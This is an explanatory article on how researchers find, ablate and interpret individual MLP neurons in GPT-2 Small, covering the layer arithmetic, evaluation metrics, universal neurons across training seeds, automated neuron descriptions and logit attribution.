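# Individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small: how they are found, ablated and assigned functions

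## What a neuron in GPT-2 Small is and what ablating it means

GPT-2 Small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 simple units called neurons, for a total of 36,864. Each neuron outputs one number for each token of the text. Researchers want to know whether single neurons have functions that a person could name, such as responding to dates or making the model less confident. One of their main tools is ablation, in which they overwrite a neuron's number, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how much worse the predictions get.

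### An old model that people still study

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but at first released only a much smaller version, GPT-2 Small, and withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Sources give three different parameter counts for GPT-2 Small, though the architecture is the same. Radford, Wu and colleagues list 117 million in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the GPT-2 family. OpenAI later acknowledged that its original counts were wrong, and the usual figure is now 124 million. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) list 160 million in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which is roughly the total if the large token matrix is counted twice, because the model uses the same matrix at its input and its output.

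GPT-2 Small's output is poor by current standards, but researchers still use it because anyone can download the weights, run them on modest hardware, change any internal number and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Some experiments are only practical with a model this small. Gurnee and colleagues correlated every neuron in one copy of the model with every neuron in four others, about 5.4 billion pairs, over 100 million tokens of text. Researchers can also compare new claims about a neuron with earlier results on the same weights. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, which hosts the weights, showed about 10.1 million downloads in a month in mid-2026, though the count does not separate research from automated jobs. New studies of the model's neurons also came out that year, including *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026).

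### One layer as a sum of neurons

The model first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, using one learned vector for the token and another for its position in the text. This list is the start of the residual stream, the running state that the model keeps for each token position. Each of the 12 layers then adds to it twice. The attention half brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward half, or MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP layer, which computes

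$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step described below. $W_{in}$ is a matrix with 3,072 rows of 768 numbers, and each row holds the input weights of one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with $x$ and adds a constant from $b_{in}$. The result is large when $x$ points in the direction of the input weights. GELU turns this result into the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a column of 768 output weights in $W_{out}$, which the layer multiplies by the activation and adds to the residual stream.

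Writing the matrix product out column by column gives

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{out} + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} n_i\,w_{out}^{(i)}, \qquad n_i = \mathrm{GELU}\!\left(w_{in}^{(i)}\cdot x + b_{in}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The layer's output is a constant plus 3,072 separate contributions, and no neuron in the layer takes another neuron of the same layer as input. So if a researcher replaces $n_i$ with some other value $c$, the output changes by exactly $(c - n_i)\,w_{out}^{(i)}$ and the other 3,071 terms stay as they were. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write the ablation of one neuron in just this form, with $c$ set to the neuron's average activation. The same identity works for groups. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, splits the last MLP layer into four sets of neurons, computes each set's output separately,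 and recovers the original output to within 0.00006 in every coordinate.

This exactness holds only for the layer's own output, because everything after it responds to the changed residual stream. Removing a neuron in layer 3 alters the input to eight more layers of attention and MLP, which may amplify the change or partly undo it. After layer 11, the last layer (counting starts at 0), only a final rescaling and one matrix multiplication remain before the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues concentrate on final-layer neurons because of this short path, which also helps explain why so much work on single neurons in this model is about layer 11.

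A vector can be split into a sum in endless ways, so the choice to remove neurons needs a justification. The argument for splitting by neuron is that GELU acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. Without GELU, $W_{out}$ and $W_{in}$ would collapse into a single matrix and the choice of hidden units would be arbitrary. This gives neurons a special status in the arithmetic, but it does not guarantee that each one corresponds to anything a person would recognise, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a paper on individual neurons, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that they are the wrong unit of analysis for most of a network's behaviour.

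### GELU and its negative outputs

GELU stands for Gaussian error linear unit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For large positive inputs $\Phi(z)$ is close to 1 and the function returns its input nearly unchanged. For very negative inputs $\Phi(z)$ is close to 0, and so is the output. GPT-2 uses a slightly different formula that approximates this one, and the gap is small enough to ignore: at an input of 1, the worked examples in TensorFlow's *tf.nn.gelu* give 0.8413 for the exact version and 0.8412 for the approximation.

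In between, GELU dips below zero, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 near an input of −0.75, then climbs back towards zero as the input falls further. Papers on neurons regularly report how often a neuron "fires", but GELU has no natural cutoff between on and off, so researchers have to pick a threshold. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its activation is above 0.1. *Darkness Visible* requires the absolute value to exceed 0.1, so activations below −0.1 also count.

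| Input to GELU | Activation | Fires if activation > 0.1 | Fires if absolute value > 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | no | no |
| −1 | −0.159 | no | yes |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0.841 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2.996 | yes | yes |

The two rules disagree for every input between roughly −1.5 and −0.25. If a neuron's inputs often fall in that range, the same neuron can appear rarely active under one rule and often active under the other.

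### From the residual stream to a prediction

Before each attention half and each MLP layer, and once more at the very end, the model applies LayerNorm. For a residual stream vector $x$ this is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Researchers usually fold $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next weight matrices, so the input weights in a paper can differ from those in the downloaded file.

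Because the division uses the same denominator for all 768 coordinates, a neuron that adds a long vector to the residual stream also shrinks everything else in it. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that affect the prediction mostly through this shrinking.

After the final LayerNorm, the unembedding matrix turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A neuron that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the output through the unembedding, however active it is.

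The loss at one position, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, so lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 32 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 32.

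Most ablation results come as a percentage change in perplexity, and it helps to convert them. In *Darkness Visible* Balogh sets ten layer-11 neurons to zero at once, and perplexity over 204,800 tokens goes from 31.79 to 32.20, a rise of 1.3%. The average loss is the logarithm of each figure:

$$\ln 32.20 - \ln 31.79 = 3.472 - 3.459 \approx 0.013 \text{ nats per token}$$

Ablating the ten neurons lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 3.15% to 3.11%. This is a small effect for ten neurons together, and it gives some idea of what to expect from one. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in perplexity, 0.9% to 1.7%, corresponds to a loss increase of 0.009 to 0.017 nats. For small changes, the percentage rise in perplexity is about 100 times the loss increase in nats. This approximation is inaccurate for large changes, since a 43% rise in perplexity is a loss increase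 of 0.36 nats, not 0.43.

Absolute perplexities from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model on the same text. Radford and colleagues report 37.50 for GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which is also the source of Balogh's 31.79. They divide by the dataset's own units, such as words, where Balogh works with GPT-2's tokens, and they first undo some of the dataset's odd formatting. Only the change within one set-up carries information about a neuron. (OpenAI also removed Wikipedia pages from the training data, so this popular test text is of a kind that the model saw little of.)

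Perplexity has a blind spot, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose that token has probability 0.4 and two rivals have 0.5 and 0.1. If an ablation swaps the two rivals, the loss at that position does not change, yet the model's favourite guess is now a different token. KL divergence picks this up. It compares the whole distribution before the intervention, $P$, with the one after, $Q$:

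$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and comes to 0.64 nats in the example. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so changes at different positions cannot cancel in an average, whereas changes in loss do cancel when a neuron helps on some tokens and hurts on others. But KL divergence does not show whether a change improved or worsened the prediction, so a large value means that the neuron matters to the output, not necessarily that it helps.

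### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero or its average over a dataset, and runs the rest of the computation. The change in the output measures how much the prediction depended on the original activation. This change can vary a good deal with the replacement value.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a chosen way and copies the neuron's activation from the first run into the second. If the output shifts towards the first prompt's answer, the neuron carries information about the difference between the prompts.

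### What "neuron X does Y" has to mean

A neuron described as handling years should activate on text where years matter and be mostly inactive elsewhere. Its output weights should make year tokens more or less likely, or supply something that later layers use to process years. Removing it should damage predictions about years more than it damages other predictions, and more than removing an arbitrary neuron would.

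People often look only at when a neuron is active, which can mislead them badly. In GPT-2 Medium, the next model up in size, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are far more active when the next token is a year, but whose output weights lower the probability of years. Someone who looked only at activations would get the sign of the effect wrong. Output weights show how a neuron would affect token probabilities if it were active, but not when it is active.

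A neuron can also pass the first test and fail the last. Balogh labels neuron 11.2123 (layer 11, index 2123) an "exception handler" because it fires on 80.7% of the tokens where the last MLP layer behaves least like a linear function and on 0.4% of those where it behaves most like one. But zeroing the neuron changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and in *Darkness Visible* Balogh describes it as indicating what the layer is doing without causally controlling it.

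If ablating a neuron has little or no effect, the neuron may be idle, or other neurons may compensate for its loss. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons, and they warn that redundant paths through the model complicate ablation studies. If three neurons have the same function, removing any one of them may barely affect the model's performance. Distinguishing an idle neuron from a redundant one takes further experiments, such as removing the whole group.

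### Two sets of weights under one name

"GPT-2 Small" can mean the weights that OpenAI released or any of five models with the same layout that a Stanford group, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, trained from scratch. Stanford CRFM (2021) trained each from a different random seed for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's unreleased training set, and saved 610 snapshots of each during training. The group wanted to encourage research on how randomness affects what a model learns. It also changed how the attention halves scale their scores to stop training runs from crashing, so the models differ slightly from OpenAI's design. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* list names the five Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse. Gurnee and colleagues label them a to e, so their "GPT2-small-a" is Alias.

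A neuron's index does not carry over between any of these models. The architecture does not fix the order of neurons within a layer, so two neurons can trade places without changing what the model computes, as long as their rows of $W_{in}$, entries of $b_{in}$ and columns of $W_{out}$ are all swapped. Which neuron ends up as number 2123 depends on the random initialization. Most neurons also have no close counterpart in the other copies. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far a neuron's best match in each of the other copies beats a random baseline, and by this criterion 4.16% of the neurons in model a, or about 1,500 of 36,864, qualify as universal. Even those have to be found again in each copy by comparing activations.

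It matters which weights a study used, but papers do not always state this prominently. Balogh specifies the original OpenAI weights. Neuron 11.2123 in Alias is no more related to Balogh's "exception handler" than any other neuron in that layer.

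## Evidence from activations: what makes a neuron fire

A common way to guess what a neuron does is to run the model over a lot of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. Neel Nanda did this for every neuron in GPT-2 Small and published the results on a website, Neuroscope. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), the site stores 20 passages per neuron, each 1,024 tokens long, drawn from 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. A later site, Neuronpedia, gives each neuron a page and adds short machine-written descriptions. If all 20 passages for a neuron are about ice hockey, they suggest that it responds to hockey, but they aren't enough to establish its function.

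### Why the top 20 passages can mislead

Twenty passages are a tiny sample of 9 billion tokens, and they all come from the top of the neuron's activation range. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 6 on ice hockey and 3 on tax law, and each topic accounts for one token in 10,000. The corpus then has about 900,000 tokens on each topic, but all 20 passages will be about hockey. Garde and colleagues also warn that a neuron's behaviour on its strongest examples may not represent its behaviour overall.

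Looking at weaker activations helps explain some neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) presents evidence that different concepts tend to fall in different parts of a neuron's activation range. Its GPT-2 examples include a neuron whose concepts partly separate by activation level and another whose concepts overlap completely.

Labels produced this way can be very loose. Neuronpedia has two machine-written descriptions of neuron 0.0, the first neuron of the first layer. GPT-4 Turbo's is about words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5's is about one particular NBA player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither has a score on the site. Neuronpedia has no activating text for neuron 0.2991, which may be useless or may respond to something that the site's text sample did not contain.

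A more serious problem is that the pattern can depend on which collection of text the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and reported it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed the model 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked up the ones that most activated neuron 221. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and opened with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

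To see how general the effect was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether each set was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten sets and 14% of the random draws. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. So in BERT, a clear pattern in the top ten was not evidence that a neuron was a better unit to study than a random mixture.

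Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of this to the text. Each collection covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from BERT's internal state. Within a collection, BERT represents similar sentences by similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. Some neurons were still consistently related to particular words. For 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as activation rose in all four collections. Chance would give about 1.7% in a single collection and far less in all four.

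These results may not fully apply to GPT-2 Small. The "neurons" in the BERT paper are the 768 coordinates of the model's final state, which correspond to GPT-2's residual stream rather than to the hidden units of an MLP layer. No activation function acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there was less reason to expect them to be meaningful, and the tie with random directions may not hold for MLP neurons. The problem with narrow text collections applies to both kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that using the Pile, a public corpus built from many smaller ones, reduces the risk because the top examples for a neuron usually come from more than one source. The illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Neuroscope's passages for GPT-2 Small all come from a single web corpus, though one that resembles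 the model's training data.

### Matching neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues used a test that does not depend on anyone reading passages. If models trained from different random seeds keep developing a neuron with the same firing pattern, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They also expected such neurons to be easier to interpret. The 100 million tokens that they ran through the five Stanford replicas came from the Pile, in stretches of 512 tokens, without padding, line breaks or the marker that opens each sequence. For neuron $i$ in model a and neuron $j$ in another model $m$, they computed the Pearson correlation

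$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $v^i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s activations over all the tokens, $\mu_i$ is their mean and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Scale does not matter, so a neuron whose activations are always double another's still gets a correlation of 1. For each neuron in model a, they then took the highest correlation with any neuron in $m$.

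Any neuron will have some best match among 36,864 candidates, so this maximum needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues took the activations of a whole layer of $m$ and multiplied them by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation. The result is 3,072 artificial units, each a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. Together the mixtures hold the same information as the layer, but they no longer follow its division into neurons. If neuron $i$ matches a mixture about as well as it matches any real neuron, then all the match shows is that the two models have similar information somewhere in that layer. The excess correlation measures how much better the real neurons do:

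$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(r_{i,m} - s_{i,m}\right)$$

The sum runs over the four other models. For each model $m$, $r_{i,m}$ is neuron $i$'s highest correlation with any real neuron, and the baseline $s_{i,m}$ is its highest correlation with any random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 is universal if its baseline averages 0.25 but not if it averages 0.35. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

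"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" reports that 4.16% of neurons in GPT2-small-a are universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT2-medium-a and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. (For GPT-2 Medium it also gives the raw count, 1,253 of 98,304, which works out to 1.27%, not 1.23%.) The paper describes the high figure for GPT-2 Small as surprising. It tentatively suggests that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, citing an OpenAI finding that larger models have fewer neurons with good verbal descriptions, but leaves the question open.

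Pythia-160M does not fit this explanation well. Like GPT-2 Small, it has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, but its percentage is close to GPT-2 Medium's. The two small models differ in their training text, in how they represent position, and in dropout (randomly zeroing values during training), which the GPT-2 replicas used and Pythia did not. Any of these differences could matter. Gurnee and colleagues also found more redundancy in GPT-2 Small, meaning that more of its neurons have near neighbours with similar weights. This is consistent with GPT-2 Small being the outlier but does not explain why it is.

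The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on the same five replicas with 5 million tokens. At 300,000 training steps, three quarters of the way through, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. Their 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because they counted matches with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four. At 100,000 steps, 4.74% of neurons already passed 0.5. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one snapshot were still universal at a later one, and in layers 10 and 11 the share was above 90%.

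Universal neurons also have unusual activation statistics. In all three models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the typical universal neuron has mostly negative values before GELU and an occasional very large positive one, so it barely activates on most tokens and activates strongly on a few. This is what one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Most other neurons have values that roughly follow a bell curve. A neuron can still be meaningful if it fails the universality test. For example, if one model has a neuron for all years and another has separate neurons for the 1900s and the 2000s, none of the three may have a close enough match to qualify.

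### Testing a label on every token

A correlation shows that two neurons fire together without showing what they fire on. To find that out, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token, such as whether it contains a digit or is all in capitals. The language-processing library spaCy supplied grammatical labels, and the Pile's own source tags supplied others. The score for a neuron and a label is the share of the neuron's variance that the label accounts for:

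$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere, $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens where it applies, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. A score of 1 means whether the label applies fully determines the activation, and 0 means it does not help predict the activation.

Suppose a label applies to 1% of tokens. On those tokens the neuron's activation has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and on all others it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01. The score is 0.82. Now suppose the neuron responds the same way to another 1% of tokens that the label does not cover. The label is as accurate as before on the tokens it covers, but the score falls to 0.42. This is a big advantage over reading top examples, which would reveal the other tokens only if some of them reached the top 20.

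### The neuron families

With these tests and a good deal of manual sorting, Gurnee and colleagues grouped many of the universal neurons into families.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are common | Model of the main example set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers | GPT-2 Medium |
| Alphabet (a type of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | No separate figure | GPT-2 Medium |
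| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 | GPT-2 Medium |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 | GPT-2 Small |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | Spread through the model | GPT-2 Medium |
| Semantic | Topics, places, languages and types of document | No separate figure | GPT-2 Medium |

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 Medium, including the best-known result, that 18 of the 26 English letters have a universal alphabet neuron. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, twice as many as GPT-2 Small, so findings about its layers 4–6 don't necessarily apply to the same layers in GPT-2 Small. A set of 20 position neurons has been identified in GPT-2 Small itself.

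Unigram neurons are the most common type, which is a little odd because the model already has a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the early neurons extend those vectors and give the model room for more detail about each token. The word "on" has four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. Neurons that look like duplicates can differ in which of these versions they respond to, or in whether they respond when the same letters fall inside a longer word. Position neurons are also unexpected, because the model already has a learned vector for each position. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues measured the mutual information between activation and position, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

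The semantic family includes neurons that respond most strongly to places in Canada, in Japan or in Latin America, and many that are active on any non-English text. The automated tests cover this family worst, because it is much harder for a program to label every token that belongs to a topic than every token that contains a digit. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's source tags and a set of hand-labelled topics instead, and they expect that this missed many interpretable neurons.

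The families also describe only neurons that passed the universality test. This leaves out almost 96% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small, including any that respond to something clear but have no close match in the other runs. The table is therefore not a complete account of what GPT-2 Small's neurons respond to.

### Descriptions written by GPT-4

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to automate the reading of top examples. They used GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 307,200 neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. They gave GPT-4 the 20 texts that most activated a neuron, along with the activations, and asked for a short description. A second model then received only the description and some text, and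 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Bills and colleagues also used a stricter score, based on ablation. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones in the running model and measured how much the output changed, compared with how much it changed when they used the neuron's average activation instead. Predictions from a good description should change the output much less than the average does. This score took a lot of computation, so they relied mostly on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

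OpenAI reported in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored badly. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, even on a test set that included their top-activating texts. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models. GPT-4 descriptions also exist for the neurons in GPT-2 Small, and Garde and colleagues made them available next to the Neuroscope passages.

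Even the high scores were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored 0.8 or more and wrote new test sentences for each. The neurons fired in 64% of cases where a sentence contained something that fitted their description, but the text fitted the description in only 50% of the cases where they fired. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a mention of Wednesday but not of Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A higher threshold might have raised the 50% figure but could only have lowered the 64%.

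They also showed how a bad description can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" while its description reads "2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten texts, five from the neuron's top examples and five chosen at random. None of the top examples would peak on "2001", and random texts rarely contain it, so the mistake would almost never affect the score. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new sentences, but all 300 had high original scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

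Part of the trouble comes from trying to describe each neuron in one short phrase. More recent work on larger models, such as *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), gives a neuron several descriptions, one for each of its meanings.

### A response is not a use

All of this evidence, from the 20 passages to the correlations across seeds, concerns what makes a neuron fire but doesn't establish whether or how the model uses the activation. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses, and they tested the second directly with activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with those from a run on the year 2000. If the altered neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They found no task where changing a single neuron had this kind of effect.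 When they changed groups of neurons, those with the best-scoring GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones on most tasks.

Nandan and colleagues report a large effect from ablating all the universal neurons in GPT-2 Small at once, but that doesn't show what any one of them does. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Both neurons would have the same top passages, the same matches in other training runs and the same GPT-4 description. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what the neuron writes to the residual stream, or change its activation and see what happens.

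## Evidence from weights: what a neuron reads and writes

Researchers can work out which tokens' logits a neuron raises or lowers without running any text through the model. In a technique called logit attribution, they multiply the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it raises the logits of tokens with positive scores and lowers the logits of tokens with negative scores.

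### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of 768, the vocabulary had four tokens, and a neuron had output weights (0.5, −0.2). Each token's score is the dot product of its row in the unembedding with these weights. The row for "1985" is (1.6, −0.5), so its score is 1.6 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.9.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score | Logit change at activation 2 | Probability before | Probability after |
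|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | (2.0, 0.0) | 1.0 | +2.0 | 10% | 39% |
| 1985 | (1.6, −0.5) | 0.9 | +1.8 | 10% | 32% |
| cat | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20% | 11% |
| the | (−0.4, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.6 | 60% | 18% |

The last column comes from multiplying each probability by the exponential of the logit change and rescaling so that the total is 1. "Cat" loses almost half its probability even though the neuron leaves its logit alone, because the two years now take a larger share. In general,

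$$p_{\text{after}}(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{before}}(w)\,\exp(n\,s_w), \qquad s_w = u_w\cdot w_{out}$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row, $s_w$ its score and $n$ the neuron's activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call $s_w$ the static score and $n$ the dynamic coefficient. The weights determine $s_w$, but $n$ depends on the text, so a neuron with large scores for years may still have little effect on predictions if it is rarely active. Negative activations reverse the effect, but only weakly, because GELU barely dips below zero.

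The example also leaves out the final LayerNorm. If its denominator doubles, the same activation moves the logits half as far. The scores are therefore useful for comparing tokens, but not for measuring the size of the neuron's effect. They don't work at all for entropy neurons, which act mainly through LayerNorm. For a neuron before the last layer, they include only its direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

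### Whether people can interpret the scores

Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 120 in all, and gave graduate students the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes per neuron looking for patterns that covered at least four of the tokens. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students found that 37% of the tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread.

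This result supports interpreting single neurons more than the BERT study did, where random directions looked as meaningful as real neurons. Geva and colleagues also tested the whole output of an MLP layer, which combines all its neurons. Excluding patterns made up of punctuation and very common words, 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, against 36.7% for single neurons. Splitting the layer into neurons therefore makes its output easier to read, though most of the top tokens still fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because patterns are hard to spot in a list of word fragments without context.

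### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Reading token lists is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of their score distributions. They used two standard statistics. If $z$ is a token's score after subtracting the mean over the vocabulary and dividing by the standard deviation, then

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}[z^3], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}[z^4]$$

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that gives the same positive score to 100 tokens out of 50,000 and zero to the rest has a skew of about 22 and a kurtosis of about 498. If it lowers those 100 tokens instead, the skew becomes about −22 and the kurtosis stays the same. A neuron that raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of only 1, so these two statistics would not pick it out. Its variance is high, however,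 because it changes every token's score.

| Type | Effect when active | Shape of the scores | Example in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small, related set of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, mostly years |
| Suppression | Lowers a small, related set of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
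| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium-a belong to one of these types. In all five Stanford copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the very end. GPT-2's shared input and output matrix might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the count on five Pythia models, which have separate matrices. The results were largely the same.

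Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models, including GPT-2 Small. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, which would be around the tenth of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The proportions vary a lot between model families. In Microsoft's Phi models, up to 15% of a layer's neurons were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. That is five to eight times the density in GPT-2, so these types make up only a few percent of a GPT-2 layer even where they are most common.

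A neuron outside these types may still have one or more functions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, suggest that a neuron with low kurtosis may blend directions that each have high kurtosis. Their method rotates the neuron's weight vector a little towards higher kurtosis, records the direction it finds, masks the tokens responsible and repeats, up to 50 times. They tested it on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are newer and larger than GPT-2. Descriptions built from these directions beat descriptions based on top-activating text two to three times as often as they lost. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly took the top-scoring tokens and masked them, did no better than chance in Gemma 2. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the top of a token list when a neuron has no single clear function.

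### Promotion and suppression

Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. They ran 2,000 examples from Wikipedia through the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and looked at the ten neurons that wrote the longest vectors in each layer. In some cases, an MLP layer moved a token into first place and it stayed there through the final layer. The highest score such a token received from the ten neurons averaged 8.5, and the lowest averaged −4.9. In other cases, the layer moved the leading token out of first place. That token's highest and lowest scores averaged 4.0 and −3.6, and its mean score was close to zero. The leading token seemed to lose its place because the layer promoted other tokens more strongly, rather than because it suppressed the leading one.

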